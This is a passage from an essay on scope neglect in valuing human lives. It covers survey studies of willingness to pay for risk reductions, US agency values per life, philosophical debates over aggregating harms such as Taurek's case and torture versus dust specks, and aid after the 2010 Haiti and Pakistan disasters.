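But people also responded to how a cut ranked among the three they were shown. They offered more for a cut of 1.33 when it was the largest of the three than others offered for a cut of 2.43 when it was the smallest. Carson and Mitchell suspect that people answered strategically, since someone who wants the town to install the best filter has a reason to exaggerate its value. The research on joint evaluation suggests a simpler explanation, that people judged each cut by comparing it with the other two. Correcting for position lowers the elasticities implied by Carson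 and Mitchell's two main equations from 0.63 to 0.54 and from 0.46 to 0.36.

Carson and Mitchell conclude that the answers fit economic theory, because people offered more for larger cuts in risk, but at a declining rate. The theory allows some decline, but far less than they found when the risks are a few in 100,000 and the payments are below $40. Their corrected equations give the following values per life, in 1985 dollars, for the smallest and largest cuts.

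| Elasticity in the equation | Value per life, cut of 0.04 per 100,000 | Value per life, cut of 8.93 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | $1.7 million | $137,000 |
| 0.36 | $3.5 million | $113,000 |

Carson and Mitchell attribute the generally low values to the delay before cancer appears, since people care less about a death decades away. That is reasonable, but the delay was the same for every cut, so it cannot explain why a life is worth 12 to 31 times as much in one column as in the other.

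### Telephone surveys, dots and a heart drug

In 1999 James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed surveys on health risks and found that most were poorly designed to test whether offers responded to the size of the risk. They then ran telephone surveys with both between-person and within-person tests. Offers generally differed less than they should under standard theory. They also repeated a 1997 study that had produced a plausible value of life, and found that offers were seriously insensitive to the size of the risk. A plausible value is therefore weak evidence that a survey worked. If people offer $100 whatever the risk, a researcher who asks about a cut of 1 in 100,000 will calculate a plausible value of life of $10 million.

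A Canadian survey showed the same problem. *How Much Will People Pay for Longevity* (Krupnick, 2001) reports values per life from C$1.2 million to C$3.8 million, depending on the size of the cut in risk respondents were asked about. Health Canada had recently used C$4.3 million per life to analyse air-quality standards. Using a figure from the survey instead would have lowered the benefit of preventing a death by about a tenth or about 70 per cent, depending on which question the agency relied on.

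Pictures seem to help people take the size of a risk reduction into account. Phaedra Corso, Hammitt and Graham reported in 2001 that the amounts people offered to pay came closest to rising in proportion to the reduction when people saw that reduction as an array of dots. A person who is unsure how 1 in 10,000 compares with 1 in 100,000 can see that one patch of dots is larger than another.

A recent Polish experiment also used a grid, in which black squares stood for deaths among 1,000 people. In *Behavioral Biases in Stated Preference Valuation of Mortality Risk Reductions*, Zawadzki, Andersson and colleagues (2026) asked 1,299 people to choose between imaginary drugs that would prevent one, two or four deaths from heart disease per 1,000 people over ten years. Each person made 12 choices, and could always choose no drug and pay nothing. The prices came from a low, medium or high range,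 assigned at random.

| Price range | Value per life, from one death prevented to two | Value per life, from one to four | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.02 million zlotys | 0.76 million | 0.73 |
| Medium | 0.91 million | 0.76 million | 0.84 |
| High | 1.13 million | 0.86 million | 0.75 |

The second improvement is three times as large as the first, and its value per life is 16 to 25 per cent lower. None of the three differences is significant at the 5 per cent level. On these figures, people's valuations were much closer to proportional than they were in Herrin.

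However, the comparison leaves out the value of preventing the first death. The statistical model has a separate term for choosing any drug over none, which covers the value of the weakest drug. In the low-price group, this term was 4.45 on the model's scale of preference, and going from one death prevented to four added another 4.72. The average person therefore valued the weakest drug nearly half as much as one that was four times as effective. The same calculation for the three price ranges gives elasticities of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. These are approximate because they use average preferences and leave out how much people vary. They suggest that people paid a good deal for having a drug at all, and then responded fairly well to how many deaths it prevented.

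### Asking about the whole country

In *The Limits of Self-Interest*, Finkel and Johnson criticise both standard methods for asking what people would pay or accept for changes in their own risk. A regulator decides for everyone, and citizens may care about other people's lives as well as their own. Finkel and Johnson therefore ask people to judge a rule on behalf of the nation, by comparing its total cost with the number of deaths it would prevent. This avoids tiny probabilities but introduces billions of dollars, which people also find hard to judge.

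The researchers ask the question in two ways. In a lives-first question, people learn that a rule would save, for example, 100 lives a year and say how much it could cost before they opposed it. In a costs-first question, they learn that a rule would cost, for example, $1 billion a year and say how many lives it would have to save. Each person gives two figures, one at which they would definitely support the rule and one at which they would definitely oppose it. The researchers calculate the value per life from the geometric mean of the two figures (the square root of their product).

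In a 2023 study, Johnson and Finkel asked 600 Americans about regulations of three sizes. Some said how much it would be worth spending to save 10, 100 and 1,000 lives. Others said how many lives would justify costs of $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. The value per life fell as the number of lives rose in the first group, but rose with the cost in the second. Whether people started with the smallest or the largest regulation made no difference.

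The same weak response produces both of these results, even though they look contradictory. Suppose that people make their answer only five times larger whenever the given number becomes ten times larger. The answers below are invented.

| Question | Given | Answer | Value per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives first | 10 lives | $100 million | $10 million |
| Lives first | 100 lives | $500 million | $5 million |
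| Lives first | 1,000 lives | $2.5 billion | $2.5 million |
| Costs first | $100 million | 10 lives | $10 million |
| Costs first | $1 billion | 50 lives | $20 million |
| Costs first | $10 billion | 250 lives | $40 million |

The value per life is dollars divided by lives. In the lives-first question, people answer in dollars, and their answers rise too slowly, so the value per life falls. In the costs-first question, people answer in lives, and those answers rise too slowly as well, so the value per life increases. The elasticity of the answer is ln(5)/ln(10), or 0.70, in both halves of the table.

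No single view about the worth of lives could produce both sets of answers. A person who gave them all would refuse to spend more than $2.5 billion to save 1,000 lives, yet would spend $10 billion to save 250. Someone who thought each further life mattered less would answer the costs-first question by demanding *more* than ten times as many lives for ten times the cost. Different people answered the two kinds of question, so the study does not show that any individual contradicted themselves. But both groups were judging the same kinds of rule, and the reversal is strong evidence that the weak response comes partly from the way people produce numbers. A lives-first survey therefore cannot, by itself, show that people value lives less when there are more of them.

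When Johnson and Finkel averaged the answers to the two kinds of question, the value per life rose with the size of the rule. They take this as evidence against the assumption that each life has a constant value. But an ordinary average can rise simply because doubling a value adds more dollars than halving it takes away. In the invented answers, the response is equally weak in both directions, yet the ordinary averages are $10 million, $12.5 million and $21.25 million for the three sizes. The geometric mean is $10 million every time.

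In some subgroups of the study, however, answers rose in proportion to the number of lives saved, or faster. After the researchers removed extreme answers, the values per life mostly matched those that federal agencies use.

### What a billion dollars buys

If people answer badly because they have no sense of how large the numbers are, context might help. Johnson and Finkel tested this by asking 356 Americans about a rule requiring a collision warning device in every car. The participants answered once, read some comparisons, and answered again. One comparison was that $1 billion a year comes to about $3 per American, or a little less than a penny on each gallon of petrol. Another was that heart transplants cost the country $2 billion a year. A third was that saving 100 lives would be like preventing every murder by poison.

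The mean value per life rose from $4.5 million to $13.8 million in the lives-first group and from $1.7 million to $4.4 million in the costs-first group. These means exclude people who failed both attention checks, values below $10,000 or above $1 billion per life, and the top and bottom 5 per cent of the remaining values.

The lives-first result is much weaker than it looks from the means. Only 33 of the answers people gave before reading the comparisons passed the filters, compared with 50 of those they gave afterwards, so the two means describe different sets of people. The median barely moved, from about $224,000 to $228,000. The study also had no group that answered twice without reading anything in between, and some people might have changed their answers just because the researchers asked again.

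Before any filtering, the median answer in the lives-first group implied a value of $6 per life, or $600 for the whole country to save 100 people. Perhaps many people gave the amount they thought their own household should pay. After people read the comparisons, the share giving values outside the plausible range fell from 76 to 61 per cent in the lives-first group and from 32 to 17 per cent in the costs-first group. This is better evidence that the information helped than the change in the means.

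In a second experiment, Johnson and Finkel gave another 402 people the comparisons first, and asked those with implausible answers to explain them. Twenty-one people chose the explanation that life is infinitely precious, but 17 of them had given answers that valued a life at less than $10,000. This mistake is easy to make when the question gives the cost first, because a person who values lives more highly should ask for *fewer* of them in return for $1 billion. Someone who demands a million lives is valuing each one at $1,000, even though she may feel that she is taking a stand for human life.

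### Deaths against jobs

A survey can avoid some of these problems by asking people to choose between complete outcomes instead of coming up with a number. *Moral preferences over health-wealth trade-offs* (Filippin and Mantovani, 2025) reports a December 2021 survey of 2,490 people in Italy, Britain and the United States. Each person made 25 choices, each between two pandemic scenarios for their own country, one with fewer deaths and the other with fewer lost jobs.

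People's choices depended on how many jobs were lost for each life saved. They chose fewer deaths 92 per cent of the time when one job was lost for every four lives saved, but 40 per cent of the time when 100 jobs were lost for every life. About a third of the British and American participants, and 15 per cent of the Italians, chose fewer deaths at every rate they saw.

Filippin and Mantovani then estimated how many jobs people would give up to save one more life, using only those who responded to the exchange rate. If F is the number of deaths and J the number of jobs lost, their model gives

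jobs per life = (1 − α)/α × [(F̄ − F)/(J̄ − J)]^(ρ − 1),

where F̄ and J̄ are fixed limits above the worst scenarios. The weight α shows how much people care about jobs compared with deaths, and ρ shows whether their concern flattens out. If ρ is 1, the bracket drops out and a life is worth the same number of jobs everywhere. The estimate was 1.21. With ρ above 1, the value of saving one more life falls as unavoidable deaths increase, because F̄ − F shrinks. In the same way, people care less about one more lost job when many others have already gone.

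This is psychophysical numbing, but it is mild. Across all the scenarios, one life was worth between 11 and 20 jobs, about a twofold range, while the values from Herrin varied at least twelvefold. Seeing both sides of each trade probably made the values steadier, though people may also find jobs and deaths easier to compare than dollars and tiny risks. The estimate for Americans was 1.47, while the estimate for Italians, 1.06, was not reliably different from what a constant value per life would give. The samples were not representative, so the differences between countries may not hold for their populations.

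### What US agencies use

When Johnson and Finkel wrote in 2022, federal agencies valued each life at between $3 million and $10 million. Agencies raise their figures over time for inflation and growing incomes. The Department of Transportation's guidance sets the value at $13.7 million in 2024 prices. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long started from a base value of $7.4 million in 2006 prices, or about $11.5 million in 2024 prices when adjusted only for inflation. Each agency applies its own figure to every life, however many lives a rule would save.

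In January 2026 the EPA said it would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, two of the most important air pollutants. It announced this in its economic analysis of a rule on gas turbines, which power stations use to generate electricity. It said earlier estimates had given a false impression of precision. It said it would keep estimating the change in emissions, and would return to dollar values once it had enough confidence in the modelling.

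Estimates of both the number of deaths and the value of each are uncertain, which an agency could show with a range. If it leaves the benefit out instead, the rule's costs remain in dollars and readers can easily take the blank for a zero. Suppose a rule costs $300 million a year and prevents 100 deaths from fine particles. At $11.5 million per life, its benefits are $1.15 billion, or $850 million more than its costs. Without a value for the deaths, the only dollar figure is the $300 million cost, which would be the same if the rule prevented 1,000 deaths.

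## One life against fifty, and one torture against countless dust specks

When an agency multiplies a dollar value per life by the number of deaths a rule would prevent, it assumes that saving a hundred people is exactly a hundred times as valuable as saving one. People who say it is a mistake to value saving 20 people and saving 200 equally often assume this too, but they only need to assume that saving 200 is clearly worth more. Some philosophers, however, deny that harms to different people add up at all, and others think they add up only when they are similar in size.

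### Does equal worth mean proportional value?

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, who ran the refugee-camp experiments, sum up their standard as "a life is a life". By that standard, saving 200 people is worth twice as much as saving 100 in the same circumstances, however many others remain in danger. This doesn't follow from the equal worth of every life alone. Suppose an agency values the rescue of N people at the square root of N. It treats everyone alike, since swapping one person for another doesn't change the value, yet it counts saving a hundred people as only ten times as good as saving one.

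The proportional rule also assumes that the value of saving one person doesn't depend on how many others survive. If each rescue adds the same amount v, saving N people is worth N × v. This is plausible because a woman's life is worth no less to her when ninety-nine other people have also survived. Under the square-root rule, the hundredth rescue is worth a twentieth of the first, but nothing about the hundred people determines which of them is the hundredth.

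The square-root rule also leads to strange choices about risk. Suppose a hundred people are in danger. Plan A would save 25 of them, picked at random, while plan B has an even chance of saving everyone or no one. Under the rule, plan A is worth √25, or 5, and plan B is worth half of √100, also 5, even though each person has a 25 per cent chance of living under plan A and 50 per cent under plan B. With an even flatter curve, plan A would score higher, and all hundred people would have reason to object.

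### David and the five

The philosopher John Taurek thought it was a mistake to add up lives. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he imagines owning a supply of a life-saving drug. One person, David, needs all of it to survive, and five others need a fifth each. If all six were strangers, Taurek would flip a coin to decide between David and the five. He would do the same with one person and fifty.

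Ben Bradley calls the principle behind the coin toss "Equal Greatest Chance". It requires a rescuer to give each person the greatest chance of survival that everyone else can have too. That chance is 50 per cent here, because the drug can save only one side.

In one of his arguments, Taurek says that if David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging anyone. Taurek holds that a third party may do for David whatever David may do for himself, so nobody has a duty to save the five. He accepts that the same reasoning allows a rescuer to save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die, because the arm's owner could refuse to give it up.

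His other argument is about what makes an outcome worse. If someone tells David that five deaths are worse than one, David can ask "worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose only their own life. Taurek would save five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, because he would add up what they are worth to him. But he cares about a person's death because of what that person loses, and he thinks no one suffers all five losses.

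In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replied that only the person who would be harmed may put their own interests first. A man may keep his arm rather than save a stranger's life because the arm is his, but a bystander who would lose nothing either way cannot use that justification for saving the arm. This seems a sufficient answer to the argument from ownership. Most people find it easier to believe that they have some special freedom to decide about their own bodies than that a bystander may save an arm and let someone die.

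Parfit also denied that sums of suffering are mysterious. Someone who has fifty headaches over a year suffers more than someone who has one, though he never feels all fifty at once. Similarly, there is more suffering if fifty people have one headache each than if one person does, though nobody feels all of it. Taurek could grant this and insist that the larger amount matters no more, but then a million people in agony would be no worse than one. Parfit could think of only one other writer who accepted that, C. S. Lewis.

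Flipping a coin appeals mainly because it seems to show equal concern for all six people. Parfit thought counting lives does too: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He agreed that flipping a coin has some value, since it gives David a chance, but thought the lives of the five outweigh it.

*Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* also holds that numbers count, but allows that tossing a coin may be right when the groups are almost the same size, such as 1,000,000 and 1,000,001. Another compromise is a lottery weighted by the size of each group, which would give David one chance in six. The table shows how many people would survive on average under each rule.

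| Sizes of the two groups | Always save the larger | Flip a coin | Weighted lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | 5 | 3 | 4.3 |
| 50 and 1 | 50 | 25.5 | 49.0 |
| 1,000,001 and 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 | 1,000,000.5 | 1,000,000.5 |

In the last row, flipping a coin saves half a life fewer on average than saving the larger group, but it gives a million people an even chance they would otherwise not have. With fifty against one, it saves 24.5 fewer lives on average and gives one person that chance. Someone can therefore respect the reason for flipping a coin and still think that this reason rarely decides the matter.

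Public agencies have a further reason to save the larger number, because they set their policies before anyone knows who will need help. If six people are each equally likely to be the one who needs the whole dose, all six should prefer a policy of saving the other five, because it gives each of them a 5 in 6 chance of living, while flipping a coin gives each only a 1 in 2 chance.

This argument fails if David already knows that he will need the whole dose. Taurek considers a rescue service that David has helped to pay for, and suggests flipping a coin, because it would be unfair to charge David for help he could never receive. Parfit answers that the five should pay David's share.

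Even if Taurek is right, his view doesn't justify flat answers in most of the surveys. He would flip a coin when the groups' interests conflict, but a programme that saves 200 people usually takes nothing from the 20 people a smaller programme would save. If a rescuer can save Ann alone or, just as easily, both Ann and Bob, then Bob has a complaint if the rescuer saves only Ann, but Ann has no complaint if the rescuer saves them both.

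If a donor paid more to save 200 people than to save 20, the extra money would be for the other 180. She might say she has no reason to pay more, because none of the 200 stands to lose more than any of the 20. But if she would give $5 to save one of those 180 alone, the presence of the first 20 is no reason to refuse.

Overlapping groups raise another problem for Taurek. Suppose a third person, Carl, is also in danger. Under Taurek's rule, we would flip a coin to choose between saving Ann and saving Carl, and also between saving Carl and saving both Ann and Bob. If flipping a coin meant that both options were equally good, saving Ann and Bob would be no better than saving Ann alone, which is absurd. Taurek acknowledges in a footnote that it isn't obvious how his view would handle such groups.

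### When a whole group could disappear

Dickert and colleagues describe a threshold curve on which lives count in proportion to their number until losses threaten a group's survival, after which each further life counts for more. They also mention that if a group needs a certain number of members to survive, value might rise steeply up to that number and then level off or even fall. A village that needs forty people to keep its harbour open would then have a special reason to want a fortieth survivor. But the forty-first person has just as much to lose, and would rightly object to anyone who treated her rescue as worth less.

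Parfit described the most extreme case in 1984. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and the second would kill only 80 million more. Measured by deaths, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the second difference was much greater, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time.

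This reasoning does not require any life to be worth more than another. The additional loss is all the people who would never live, and one can count them like everyone else, if one thinks they count at all. Someone who mourns a language or a way of life is adding a different kind of loss to the deaths. In both cases the total loss rises more than proportionally with the number of deaths because something else is lost too, so the proportional rule can still hold for the lives themselves.

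Concern for a group's survival also doesn't justify placing the same value on different numbers of human lives. Someone who cared only about the survival of a species could reasonably value all small losses equally, as some shoppers in the bird survey may have done. But hardly anyone would say that human deaths don't matter until a whole people is close to extinction.

### Discounting twice

Diminishing value makes sense for money. An extra $10,000 does more good for a poor family than for a rich one, so economists distinguish income from utility, which is how much good something does a person. Greene and Baron (2001), in *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, asked people to judge distributions of money or life expectancy and to rate the utility of each individual's outcome. As expected, the judgements were less sensitive to differences at the high end of each scale. Greene and Baron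 then described the distributions using the utility ratings instead of dollars or years. The judgements were again less sensitive at the high end, to a similar degree, even though the ratings already accounted for diminishing value.

Suppose, for example, that people take a square root each time. Incomes of $10,000, $40,000 and $160,000 then have utilities of 1, 2 and 4. If people discount those utilities again, they judge the outcomes as worth 1, 1.4 and 2, so the largest income counts only twice as much as the smallest even though it does four times as much good. Greene and Baron found a similar pattern in one experiment with gambles. They conclude that people take a reasonable rule of thumb too far, and that this may partly explain resistance to utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about the greatest total well-being.

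The study's participants did not judge numbers of lives saved, so the study supports only a conjecture about scope neglect. People may be used to the idea that each additional amount of a good thing matters less, and may apply it to lives without asking whether it fits.

Some second discount in the study itself can be defended, because many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off, even after allowing for how much good it does. That reason can't justify discounting lives when everyone in danger stands to lose the same thing. For example, the two-hundredth person a lifeboat crew rescues was no better off in the water than the first.

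### Fifty years of torture or a speck in every eye

So far everyone in danger has faced the same harm. In 2007 the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked his readers to choose between two very unequal harms to other people: one person being tortured for fifty years, or 3^^^3 people each getting a speck of dust in the eye that they barely notice before blinking it away. He ruled out side effects such as car crashes.

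The carets stand for repeated powers. 3^^3 means 3 to the power of 27, which is about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one below, and the tower is about 7.6 trillion threes high. A tower of only four threes makes a number with more than three trillion digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits.

If harms add up across people, and torture is only a finite number of times as bad as a speck, the specks are worse. Even if the torture is a trillion trillion times as bad, a trillion trillion specks would equal it, and 3^^^3 is vastly larger. Yudkowsky concluded that one should choose the torture, and many of his readers were appalled. The argument was still going in March 2026, when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog sided with the utilitarians in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*.

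The philosopher Alastair Norcross had defended a less extreme claim in 1997, that enough mild headaches could outweigh one person's death. He pointed out that a lower national speed limit would save lives, yet most people think it acceptable to keep the higher one for convenience. About one person dies on American roads for every 80 million miles driven. If 20 million people with headaches each drove four miles to buy a painkiller, about one person would die, yet few would say that they should all have stayed at home.

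Similar reasoning applies to the specks. If a lottery chose the torture victim, each of the 3^^^3 people would face a 1 in 3^^^3 risk. Everyone accepts far greater risks of terrible harm for trivial reasons, as when they cross a road to buy a newspaper. So all of them could reasonably prefer the lottery to the speck.

But the argument depends on everyone sharing the risk. Drivers who face the danger of a higher speed limit also get its convenience, while someone who already knows that he will be tortured gets nothing in return for saving other people from specks. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon described a similar case in 1998. A technician is trapped in a television station, receiving painful electric shocks, and his colleagues can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks they must free him at once, however many people are watching, and one can agree with him while still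 supporting the present speed limit.

Safety regulation can look like either case. A rule that costs $1 billion a year takes about $3 from each American, so a cost-benefit analysis weighs the sum of hundreds of millions of tiny losses against the deaths the rule would prevent. That comparison is easier to defend when nobody can tell in advance who would die, because each person is then weighing $3 against a small reduction in their own risk, but harder when the danger falls mainly on people who live beside one factory.

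### Why the specks might not add up

In his reply to Taurek, Parfit examined the main reasons for refusing to add up small harms. He imagined a choice between saving one person, Z, from a day of agony and saving many others from a day of minor pain. He then supposed that one would help Z no matter how many others there were.

One possible reason to help Z is that Z would be the worst-off person, and justice gives priority to the worst off. Parfit tested this by supposing that the others had been in agony the day before, while Z had felt only minor pain. Whoever is not helped will then have had one day of agony and one day of minor pain, so Z's life as a whole would be no worse than theirs. If one still wants to help Z in this case, the reason is not that Z would be the worst off.

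Another is that agony is infinitely worse than minor pain. Parfit replies that Z himself would rather have the one day of agony than a thousand days of minor pain. If so, the agony is worse by only a finite amount. This reply is more convincing for a day of agony than for fifty years of torture, which some people would not accept to prevent dust specks, however many there were.

A third possibility is that minor pains fall below a threshold and don't count morally, so any number of them still adds up to zero. This is more plausible for dust specks than for headaches. But a speck every second for a year would be dreadful, so a single one can hardly count for nothing unless the harm comes entirely from the repetition.

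Parfit sees two options for someone who rejects these reasons but still wants to help Z. They can agree with Taurek that pains in different lives don't add up, or they can deny that one must always prevent the worse outcome. The second option lets them say that a great many minor pains are worse in total, but that Z has the more urgent claim to help. It also lets them save a million people before one when all face the same harm.

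### One small step at a time

Another argument for choosing torture doesn't require comparing it directly with specks. Slightly milder torture for each of a thousand people seems worse than fifty years of torture for one person. Making the torture slightly milder again, but inflicting it on each of a million people, seems worse still. In the table, torture is assumed to be a trillion times as bad as a speck, and each step is assumed to make the harm to each person 10 per cent milder and multiply the number of people by a thousand.

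| Step | Harm to each person | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Fifty years of torture | 1 |
| 1 | 90 per cent as bad | 1,000 |
| 2 | 81 per cent as bad | 1 million |
| 100 | About 0.003 per cent as bad | 10^300 |
| 263 | About as bad as a speck | 10^789 |

The number in the last row is far larger than the number of atoms in the universe but negligible beside 3^^^3. The argument relies on these premises:

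- A slightly milder harm to a thousand times as many people is always worse.
- If one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, then the first is worse than the third.
- A finite number of small steps leads from torture to a speck.

If all three premises are true, some number of dust specks is worse than the torture. This conclusion is hard to accept, but each premise is also hard to reject.

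Larry Temkin, who set out an argument of this kind in 1996, rejects transitivity, the premise that lets one chain the comparisons together. On his view, different considerations matter in different comparisons. The number of people matters a great deal when two harms are close in severity, but it may not matter at all when one is torture and the other is trivial. Every step in the table can then make things worse even though the last row is better than the first.

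The drawback is that someone who holds this view can have preferences that form a loop. Starting from the specks, they would see each move back up the table as an improvement, and after 263 moves they would reach the torture. They would then think it better to return to the specks.

Defenders of limited aggregation let smaller harms count against a larger one only if each is serious enough by comparison. In 2014, Alex Voorhoeve proposed testing this by asking whether a person could reasonably put avoiding the smaller harm herself before saving a stranger from the larger one. She could reasonably refuse to lose a leg to save a stranger's life, so enough lost legs can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can, because she couldn't reasonably refuse to bear a headache to save a life.

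Voorhoeve can accept each small step as a separate choice but deny that the choices form a single ranking. Suppose a lost leg counts against a death, and a broken wrist counts against a lost leg, but a broken wrist doesn't count against a death. A rescuer can save one person's life, a thousand people's legs or ten million people's wrists. The wrists don't count because a life is at stake, and the legs outweigh the life, so she should save the legs. If a passer-by then saves the dying person, the wrists count again and she should save them instead, even though nothing has changed for the people with injured legs or wrists. Defenders of the rule accept this result because they think the strength of a claim depends on which others it competes with.

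A total ban on adding up smaller harms would be much less plausible. Scanlon's theory originally compared only individual complaints, so people could not combine theirs. Suppose a doctor can give either twenty more years of life to one person or five more years to each of a thousand people. Comparing individuals favours the one person, because nobody in the larger group would gain as much, even though the thousand would gain 5,000 years in total. Limited aggregation can favour the thousand, because five years of life is a serious matter even compared with twenty.

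One can also reject the step premise because the argument resembles the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but if that were always true, a single grain would be a heap. Most people conclude that "heap" is vague and that the premise about removing one grain must fail somewhere.

*Sorites on what matters* argues against treating the two arguments alike, partly because of what it calls hypersensitivity. If the premise about milder harms fails at some step, making a pain very slightly milder must have an enormous effect on how the number of sufferers matters. A thousand times as many sufferers would make things worse at one level of pain but not at the level just below it. It is much easier to believe that the word "heap" has no exact boundary than that a barely noticeable difference in pain has such a large effect.

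Limited aggregation fits more ordinary judgements than the other answers do, but its shifting choices are a real drawback. The dispute matters little for most of the experiments with lives, because they compare smaller and larger numbers of deaths. Temkin, Voorhoeve and the utilitarians could all agree that saving 200 people is better than saving 20.

### Can anyone imagine that many specks?

Most people who reject the torture do so because it seems obvious that no number of specks could be worse. The philosopher John Broome considers this intuition worthless as evidence. In 2004 he wrote that even excellent philosophers have no intuitive grasp of tens of billions of people and that "these numbers are beyond intuition". He compared the problem to building bridges. Early builders could judge by eye whether a log would bear their weight, but engineers spanning wide rivers with steel had to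 rely on theory.

Broome was challenging intuitions about very large populations, above all the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion. This is Parfit's name for the claim that, for any population of ten billion very happy people, some vastly larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Huemer (2008), in *In defence of repugnance*, accepts the claim and argues that several distorting influences may contribute to the intuition against it. *Why we should distrust the repugnant intuition* follows Broome and adds that people who try to imagine such quantities do so inexactly.

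As Huemer argues in *Revisionary intuitionism* (2008), abstract principles are often less open to such distortion than judgements about particular cases. Transitivity is plausibly one of these principles. But the argument from small steps also needs the premise that it is always worse for a thousand times as many people to suffer a slightly milder harm. Near the bottom of the table, this means comparing 10^783 people with 10^786, and nobody can picture either number. People who accept the premise there are either extending a judgement about one person and a thousand or relying on theory, as Broome recommends.

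Pummer defends the opposing intuition in *Intuitions about large number cases* (2013). He compares two years of excruciating torture with very mild hangnail pains that each last a minute and are each felt by a different person. He grants that nobody can properly imagine billions of years of such pains, but he thinks we can work out how they would seem to someone who could.

A year contains about 525,000 minutes, so Pummer begins with people who have hangnail pain continuously for a year. Two years of torture seems worse than 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 years of hangnail pain. He argues that if some larger number would reverse this judgement, people should become less confident in it as the number grows, but he and many others do not. He therefore has some reason to believe that no number of years of hangnail pain would seem worse than the torture, even to someone with a perfect imagination. Spreading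 the pains across separate people should only strengthen the judgement.

Pummer also considers an argument in the other direction. Perhaps 10,000 hangnail pains, about a week's worth, are worse than one second of torture. If so, 20,000 should be worse than two seconds, and so on. Pummer replies that many people lose confidence in this reasoning once the torture lasts for minutes or hours, long before the numbers become unimaginable.

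At that ratio, his own series would have to reach about 630 billion minutes of hangnail pain, or 1.2 million years, because two years contains about 63 million seconds. The series stops at 128 years, about a hundredth of one per cent of that. Pummer thinks that people can imagine tens of thousands of years' worth, as football fans can picture a full stadium, but even that is only a few per cent of the total. Someone whose judgement would reverse at 1.2 million years might notice no loss of confidence at 128 years.

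Scope neglect poses a more serious problem for the argument. People who barely respond to numbers will remain equally confident as the number doubles, whether or not a larger number ought to change their minds. One would therefore expect steady confidence both from people who correctly see that hangnails never outweigh torture and from people who ignore the number.

Pummer's partial answer is that people can recognise that 128 years of hangnails are worse than four and still see no reason to doubt that the torture is worse than either. They are also comparing several amounts side by side, which usually makes people more sensitive to scope. But the people in Herrin, Illinois, also compared several reductions in the risk from their drinking water, and their offers rose much too slowly. So people who notice that more hangnails are worse may still misjudge how much worse.

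Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, agrees with Pummer. He considers environmental surveys, people's diminishing response to additional lives, the limits of the brain's basic sense of number and the preference for single victims, and argues that none of them gives good enough reason to dismiss intuitions about large numbers. He is right to be cautious about drawing ethical conclusions from these findings. A shopper's $80 for birds may reflect what she thinks is a fair contribution rather than how bad she thinks the deaths are. Later studies have also found little or no preference for a single victim over a group.

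None of the experiments tested torture against specks. The pandemic survey came closest by asking people to weigh deaths against lost jobs. Some of those who chose fewer deaths at every rate may have believed that no number of jobs could outweigh a death, while others may have ignored the number, and we can't tell from their choices which explanation is right for whom.

The findings can still affect how much weight the intuition deserves. Suppose someone initially thinks there is an even chance that no number of specks is worse than torture. If 90 per cent of people would have the intuition when this claim is true and only 30 per cent when it is false, having the intuition should raise her estimate to 75 per cent. But if scope neglect would give 80 per cent of people the same intuition even when the claim is false, her estimate should rise only to 53 per cent. These percentages are invented,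 but they illustrate that the experiments can at most bring her estimate back towards 50 per cent, not below it. To show that one should choose the torture, she would need an argument such as the one from small steps.

Such doubts are much weaker when the choice is between one life and fifty. Anyone can picture fifty people, perhaps as the passengers on a bus, so the belief that one ought to save them doesn't depend on imagining a number too large to grasp.

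## Aid to Haiti and Pakistan in 2010: how to correct for scope neglect

On 12 January 2010 an earthquake destroyed much of Port-au-Prince, the capital of Haiti. That summer, monsoon floods spread down the length of Pakistan. Dickert and colleagues compare the aid given after the two disasters. Donors gave more than $3 billion for about 3 million people affected in Haiti, and $2.2 billion for about 20 million in Pakistan. Pakistan had nearly seven times as many people affected but received about a quarter less money.

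Dividing the aid by the number of deaths reverses the ranking. The table uses the official tolls from Haiti's government and Pakistan's disaster authority.

| | Haiti earthquake | Pakistan floods |
|---|---|---|
| Aid | $3 billion | $2.2 billion |
| People affected | 3 million | 20 million |
| Deaths | 316,000 | 1,985 |
| Aid per person affected | $1,000 | $110 |
| Aid per death | $9,500 | $1.1 million |

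Haiti's death toll is disputed, and a report for the US aid agency USAID put it between 46,000 and 85,000. But even at the lower estimate, aid to Haiti comes to $65,000 per death, and aid to Pakistan comes to 17 times that.

Aid per person affected is the more useful figure, because aid goes to survivors. But "affected" can cover both a woman who has lost her house and a farmer with one flooded field. The two responses would have been equally generous relative to need if the average person affected in Haiti had needed nine times as much help as the average person affected in Pakistan. People in Haiti's wrecked capital surely needed more help, but nobody has shown that they needed nine times as much.

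Dickert and colleagues also warn that help may have been easier to deliver in Pakistan. This could justify sending Pakistan less money if donors want to give everyone the same help, since that help would cost less there. But donors who want to help as many people as possible with a fixed sum should send more of it where help is cheaper, at least until they have met the most urgent needs there.

### Giving by the death toll

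Evangelidis and Van den Bergh (2013), in *The Number of Fatalities Drives Disaster Aid*, found that private donations after natural disasters depended on the number of people killed, not the number of survivors who needed help. Their model estimated about $9,300 in donations per death, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Disaster Relief Donations Track Number of People Killed, Not Survivors*. At that rate, Haiti's official death toll would have brought in $2.9 billion, close to what the country received. Pakistan's would have brought in only $18 million, less than a hundredth of the actual total. A fixed rate per death therefore predicts Pakistan's aid poorly, though government aid may explain part of the gap.

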